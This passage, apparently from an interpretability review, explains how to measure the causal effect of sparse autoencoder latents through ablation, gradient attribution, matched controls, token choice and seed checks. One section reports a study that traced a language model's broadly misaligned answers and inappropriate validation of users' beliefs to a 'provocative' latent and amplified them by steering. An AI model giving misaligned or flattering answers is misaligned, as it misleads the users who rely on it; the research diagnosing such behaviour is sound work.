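Even without ablation, later layers cancel some of what earlier layers add to the activation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When they changed the strength of a layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed with it. They also found directions in which the next layer removes everything the previous one added.

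An autoencoder has to reconstruct this short-lived content along with everything else. A latent that represents it could have a large error increase and still affect nothing beyond the next layer. But that layer may use the content before removing it, so its quick removal doesn't prove that it has no function. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't show the pattern.

### Damage that a few later latents can undo

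Information that matters to the network may also have no latent at the layer under test. Researchers working with Gemma-2-2B examined sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They replaced each autoencoder's residual at the last token with its average, at every layer except the final two. The model kept only 13% of its performance, on a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance with every latent and residual replaced by its average.

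They then repeated the ablation but restored a few latents in later layers to their normal values. Restoring the most important latent at layer 18, which responds to plural subjects, had no effect. Restoring the top 25 at that layer brought performance back to about 60%, and restoring latents from layers 18 and 19 brought it to between 80% and 90%. As few as three latents from layers 16 to 21 were enough for a full recovery.

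The researchers restored the values by hand, so this isn't self-repair. The result suggests that much of what the residuals contribute to this task reaches the output through a small set of later latents. It doesn't show that this is the only route, since the restored latents may supply the answer regardless of what the residuals would have done. The results are preliminary and cover one grammatical task, on prompts where the model was already confident.

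Because the important information was in the residuals, no ranking of the latents at those layers could have found it.

### What the error increase cannot register

The increase in error is computed without any later layers, so compensation in those layers doesn't affect it. This is an advantage when a backup hides the importance of an active latent, as in the earlier case of two latents that carry the same information. If latents represented what the three name-copying heads write, ablating them would raise the error by the same amount whether or not the backup heads took over, but the effect on the output would be small if they did.

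The increase in reconstruction error doesn't reflect what later layers do, which is a drawback when they cancel a latent's contribution in normal operation. The network then depends only on whatever remains of the contribution, but the error increase measures all of it. The error increase also doesn't help find a dormant backup, since ablating a latent that is already at zero changes nothing.

A latent with a large error increase and a small output effect might therefore have a backup that takes over when it is ablated, have its effect cancelled, or represent something the network never uses. Ablating it together with other candidates can reveal a backup, and varying its value in steps can help identify cancellation. The number of runs needed to test every pair grows quickly, since 64 active latents form 2,016 pairs. Removing one suspected group first and then testing each remaining latent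 takes only about two runs per latent, but the researcher has to know which group to remove.

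## Measuring effects on the model directly, with controls

Measuring a latent's effect on the model's output avoids the main weakness of relying on the rise in reconstruction error, but the result still depends on which output the researcher measures, at which tokens, and what they compare it with.

### Ablating a latent and running the network

Direct ablation takes five steps:

1. Run the network on an input, and record its output and the activation $x$ at the layer under study.
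2. Encode $x$ to get the latent's value, $z_i$.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution, which gives $x' = x - z_i d_i$.
4. Put $x'$ in place of $x$ and run the later layers.
5. Compare the new output with the old one.

The KL divergence measures any change in the predicted probabilities, while a logit difference, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", measures one behaviour. Changing a latent can therefore produce a high KL divergence without affecting the behaviour being studied.

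Step 3 avoids the damage from splicing by keeping the residual. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids it when measuring single latents by comparing the network's output on the full reconstruction with its output on the reconstruction without the latent. Because the decoder is linear, both methods make the same edit, $-z_i d_i$, but Step 3 applies it to $x$ and the paper applies it to $\hat{x}$. The later layers aren't linear, so the measured effects can differ, and only the edit to $x$ shows what the latent does in the network's normal operation.

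The researcher also has to decide where to ablate, because a latent is often active at several tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* ablates each latent at every token except the first and measures the effect on the answer, which includes any influence that attention carries forward. Noël ablates at one token and measures the KL divergence at that token, and in some analyses also one and three tokens later. A latent can look important by one method and unimportant by the other.

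### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each latent. Let $m(x)$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference. A small change to $x$ alters $m$ by approximately the gradient times the change, so

$$m(x - z_i d_i) - m(x) \approx -z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla m(x)\big)$$

After computing the gradient once, the researcher needs only a dot product for each latent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* used this method to find groups of latents behind particular behaviours. Like the error increase, the estimate grows with $z_i$, but it also depends on the network's sensitivity to the latent's direction.

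At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, applied the method to an autoencoder with about 2 million latents. They wanted to know which latents made a language model produce misaligned answers. In their version, ablation replaces the activation's component along $d_i$ with its average, and the estimated rise in the loss on a completion is

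$$\delta_i = -(\nabla L \cdot d_i)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Measuring this by ablation would take 2 million runs for each completion.

They took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and sampled 35 pairs of completions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. For each latent, they subtracted its attribution on the aligned completion from its attribution on the misaligned one, averaged over the pairs, and kept the top 100 latents. They then added or subtracted each latent's direction while a model wrote new answers, which GPT-5 graded. They compared these latents with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the amount of misalignment, and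 the average change was larger.

They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering a model with it also increased both behaviours more than steering with any other tested latent, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Text that activated it was mostly heated political argument, so they called it the "provocative" feature.

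This is good evidence that attribution finds latents that influence the model, but the comparison with activation differences was uneven. The attribution ranking compared good and bad completions from one model, while the activation ranking compared two models, so some of attribution's advantage may come from better-chosen data. Besides the latent's own value, the component along $d_i$ includes whatever the residual and overlapping latents contribute in that direction, so a latent can receive attribution while it is off.

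Gradient estimates fail when the gradient changes between the original value and the ablated one. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of a latent's value, which is 8. The slope there is only 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts that zeroing the latent will lower the output by 0.003, but the true fall is 0.5. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. Using the slopes at 1, 3, 5 and 7 gives an estimate of 0.499.

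KL divergence from the original output can't serve as $m$, because its gradient is zero at the starting point, so every latent would score zero. Gong and colleagues showed that the intact network's gradient also can't reveal a dormant backup. Sarkar and Deka's attribution scores agreed only weakly with zero ablation, so researchers who rely on gradients should check some estimates by ablation.

### Why activation statistics can't replace an intervention

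Researchers often choose latents by checking which ones are more active when the model shows some behaviour, without intervening on the model. As described earlier, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* proves that such data may be compatible with any effect at all. The paper also explains how evidence from activations and evidence from interventions diverge in practice.

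It fits a linear probe that predicts the model's output from a latent's value across prompts. If the slope is 0.1, the probe predicts that raising the latent by 1 will raise the output by 0.1. The paper proves that the gap between this prediction and the gradient estimate is the sum of three terms, each with its own cause.

One cause of the gap between the probe and the gradient is a curved response. Suppose the output is 0 when the latent is below 4 and 1 when it is above 6, and the latent is either 0 or 10 on every prompt. The probe's slope is 0.1, but the local slope is zero on every prompt, so a small change to the latent has no effect. The probe can be right when the two disagree. Here it correctly predicts that lowering the latent from 10 to 0 will reduce the output by 1, while the gradient predicts no change.

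A probe's slope can also be misleading when the probe leaves out a correlated variable. If two latents always rise together but only one affects the later layers, a probe on the other still has a nonzero slope, even though ablating that latent has no effect.

The remaining term appears when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together. For example, a latent might have the value 10 on half the prompts, where each unit adds 1 to the output, and 0 on the rest, where the network is insensitive to it. The average edit from ablation is −5 and the average sensitivity is 0.5, so multiplying them gives an estimated effect of −2.5. The true average effect is −5, because ablation changes the latent only on the prompts where the network is sensitive to it.

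The paper tested both predictions on four pairs of language model and autoencoder. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. Latents that fire only on earlier tokens, described above, account for some of the probe's failures, but for few of those on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's predictions were also typically tens to hundreds of times too large compared with the gradient's. Ablating groups of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than ablating groups chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes.

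### One latent, many effects

Even an accurate measurement of a latent's effect on one input may be a poor guide to its effect on another. Zeroing a latent always moves the activation along the same line, $-z_i d_i$, but later layers combine that change with everything else in the context. To measure how much the effect varies, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded the change in every token's logit, and compared the directions of these changes.

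The work used three autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. One group of latents came from a task about which country a city is in. The table includes only latents with at least eight usable contexts.

| Autoencoder | Latents | Effects share one direction | Effects fit a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Matryoshka, a nested variant of TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

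The paper also selected 239 latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only three had effects in one shared direction. That makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should raise different logits each time.

These counts depend on the thresholds for calling a pattern stable. Many latents, including 62% of the eligible ReLU ones, fitted none of the paper's categories, but that doesn't show that their effects are scattered. Still, effects in one stable direction were rare under these thresholds in all three autoencoders.

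Averaging over prompts can hide a latent's effect if the latent affects different words in different prompts. Suppose a latent raises the logit of whichever word the model should copy by 5, and the prompts use 100 different words equally often. The average change in the logit of any particular word is 0.05, so a researcher who tracked one fixed word would call the latent unimportant. The average change in the logit of each prompt's correct word would be 5. Computing the KL divergence for each prompt before averaging would also stop the effects from cancelling.

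### Comparison with similar latents

Removing almost anything from an activation does some harm, so an ablation's effect needs to be compared with a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares the effect of ablating each task's selected latents with the effect of ablating 20 matched random groups.

With the ReLU autoencoder, zeroing the five latents selected for one copying task reduced accuracy from 100% to 95.7%. Zeroing the random groups reduced it to 98.3% on average, so about 40% of the drop did not depend on which latents were chosen. On a task about following made-up rules, zeroing the selected Matryoshka latents reduced accuracy to 17.9%, compared with 92.1% for the random groups. Zeroing selected groups reduced accuracy more than zeroing random ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder.

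### Where in the text to measure

A latent may fire at hundreds of tokens, and researchers commonly measure its effect at the one where it fires most strongly. Noël shows that this can distort comparisons between autoencoders, because different autoencoders assign different values, so researchers end up measuring effects at different tokens.

The problem appears in published autoencoders. Noël compared six Gemma Scope autoencoders for the same layer, pairing latents with similar decoder directions. Between any two autoencoders, only 30% to 48% of the paired latents gave the same token. Even for nearly identical latents, agreement reached only 60.2%.

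To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six TopK autoencoders from the same random starting point, so each latent began with the same direction in all six. They differed only in one training choice, such as the learning rate, the order of the data or the number of active latents. On Gemma-2-2B, two of these autoencoders gave the same token for 13.9% of latents. Random choices from the tokens where each latent fires would match for 3.5%.

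Noël then split the variance in the measured effects into parts. One part reflects disagreement between autoencoders, where a latent's effect is relatively large in one and relatively small in another. The table gives that part's share of the total variance for the same latents measured in two ways.

| Model | Latents | Each autoencoder's own top tokens | The same tokens for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
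| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens. The method replaces negative estimates with zero, so the 0.0% means only that the disagreement was too small to detect. The result for Gemma-3-1B also depends on how Noël chose the shared tokens. A second rule gave 6.3%, about half the original figure, instead of 2.4%. Both rules exclude the least consistent latents, those that never fire at the same token in all six autoencoders.

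In an earlier version of the work, Noël measured each autoencoder only at its own tokens and concluded that causal importance isn't a property of the latent, but withdrew that conclusion after measuring them all at the same tokens. Using more text doesn't solve the problem, because it adds tokens on which the autoencoders can differ. As the amount of text grew sixteenfold, agreement on the top token in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%.

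The choice of token matters within a single autoencoder too. Differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance. The latent's activation, its rank among the measured tokens and the token's place in the text together explained only 0.5% of those differences. This counts against the idea that a latent matters most where it fires most strongly, which is also where ablating it tends to raise the reconstruction error most. However, Noël recommends dividing effects by the size of the edit. If these effects were scaled that way, the scaling would have removed some of their link with activation.

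The first token of a text needs to be handled separately because many models have an unusual activation there. Including it lowered the variance explained by one Gemma Scope autoencoder from 0.863 to −3.5.

### Comparison with partly random autoencoders

Comparing a latent with matched latents from the same autoencoder can show that it stands out, but not that training found the network's own directions. To test for that, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained autoencoders with versions that have random parts. One version keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, and another keeps its random encoder. A third lets the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stays at least 0.8.

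One test, causal editing, swaps latents between prompts to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The edits changed the model's output, so the latents had causal effects. But a high score can't be evidence that the directions are special if nearly random directions score about as high.

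Each baseline kept at least one trained part, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The comparison is also between whole autoencoders, so some trained latents could still be much better than any random one.

The same paper tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct well also recover the real features, using artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

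### Testing the test

A measure based on ablation can also be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined two such scores from SAEBench. Targeted Probe Perturbation trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, on the activations. It then zeroes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether this degrades the others less. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after zeroing the latents linked to gender.

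Chanin ran each score five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. With 50 latents zeroed, the first score averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by 0.083, nearly the average score itself, for the difference to be reliable. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training makes autoencoders worse.

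On artificial data with known features, autoencoders that recovered the true directions better tended to get lower bias-removal scores at 500 latents (rank correlation −0.64). At the score's standard setting of 10 latents, the correlation was positive, but a perfect autoencoder still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

These failures don't discredit ablation in general, because both scores measure damage to added classifiers instead of the model's own output, and both grade whole autoencoders. But the same checks would suit a measure of single latents, which a researcher can repeat with new seeds and try on an artificial network where the right answer is known.

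### A full protocol in a physics model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) combines many of these controls in one study. The model, PolarBERT, processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head predicts where the neutrino came from. The head receives only that vector, so no other path to the head can compensate for an edit to it.

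They trained an autoencoder with 1,024 latents on these vectors and divided a million simulated events into separate sets, so that they never tested a latent on the data they had used to find it. They also fixed their thresholds before each test. A latent had to pass three stages:

1. Association. The latent must distinguish events that have some property from events that don't, first on one set of events and then on another.
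2. Selectivity. It must still do so when the two groups match in total charge, number of pulses, neutrino direction and other properties that might explain the difference.
3. Causal relevance. Changing it must alter a named output by more than a fixed minimum, and by clearly more than changing 20 control latents with similar firing rates.

Their best latent responded to "bright-clean" events, which are bright and have little noise. Its value was higher on a random bright-clean event than on a random dim, noisy one about 91% of the time, and it passed the selectivity test. But zeroing it raised the direction head's error by only 0.034°, about the same as the 0.024° for the controls. Setting the latent on noisy events to its value from clean ones changed nothing.

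The effect might have been spread over many latents, so they also removed 194 that fired more on cleaner events. This changed the error by −0.02°, whereas removing random groups with similar firing rates raised it by more than 7° on average. The result held in three of four autoencoders with different random seeds. In the fourth, the group happened to include a latent that was critical for reconstruction, and removing it changed the output by about 10°.

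One brightness latent behaved very differently. It fired on about 41% of events and its average value rose with total charge, but it failed the selectivity test. Removing it, or its closest equivalent in the other three autoencoders, increased the angular error by 11.6° to 14.8°. For comparison, replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56°.

A dose-response test suggests that the head does not use the latent as a measure of brightness. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues scaled the latent up or down, the error rose either way. If the head used it to measure brightness, raising it slightly should not generally do as much harm as lowering it. They conclude that the latent helps keep the vector well formed when it is near its usual value. Another possibility is that any large enough change to such a frequently active latent would produce a vector unlike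 those the head was trained on. The controls can't distinguish these explanations because they exclude latents that fire on more than 30% of events.

A second head, trained on the same vectors, served to check that the bright-clean latents could affect anything. It predicts the size of the direction head's error, and brightness and noise should help with that prediction. Its output is the logarithm of one plus the error in degrees. The ablations were then repeated with this head.

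| Latents removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| Main bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Both validated clean latents | +0.03° | +0.32 |
| 194 that fire more on cleaner events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 that fire more on noisier events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

A change of +0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error by about 1.36. Removing the main latent had a clear effect on this head in all four autoencoders, so the lack of effect on the direction head can't be due to a test too weak to detect anything.

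The two heads are a real example of the earlier thought experiment about replacing the later layers. The main latent's increase in reconstruction error is the same for both heads, but only one head depends on that latent.

The study passes the altered reconstruction to the head without adding back the residual, which is a weakness of its ablations. Splicing in the reconstruction without removing any latent changed the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, far more than the 0.034° effect of removing the main latent. The controls share this splicing error, so the comparison is still fair, but effects of a few hundredths of a degree would be easier to interpret with the residual added back.

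### What to report

A report that calls a latent causally important should state:

- the output that the latent affects, and the measure of that effect;
- the intervention, including the latent's old and new values, whether the residual stayed in place, and whether the baseline was the original activation or its reconstruction;
- the inputs and tokens, how the researcher chose them, how many there were for each latent, and whether they included special tokens;
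- the raw effect and the size of the edit, with the spread across contexts as well as the average;
- the effect of the same intervention on other latents with similar firing rates and strengths, and on latents from a partly random autoencoder if the claim is that training found the network's own directions;
- the response to several sizes of change in both directions;
- whether the result holds for autoencoders with other random seeds and training settings, and whether joint ablations suggest cancellation or a backup;
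- for gradient estimates, how well they match real ablations on a sample of latents;
- the thresholds, which of them the researcher fixed in advance, and the tests that found no effect.
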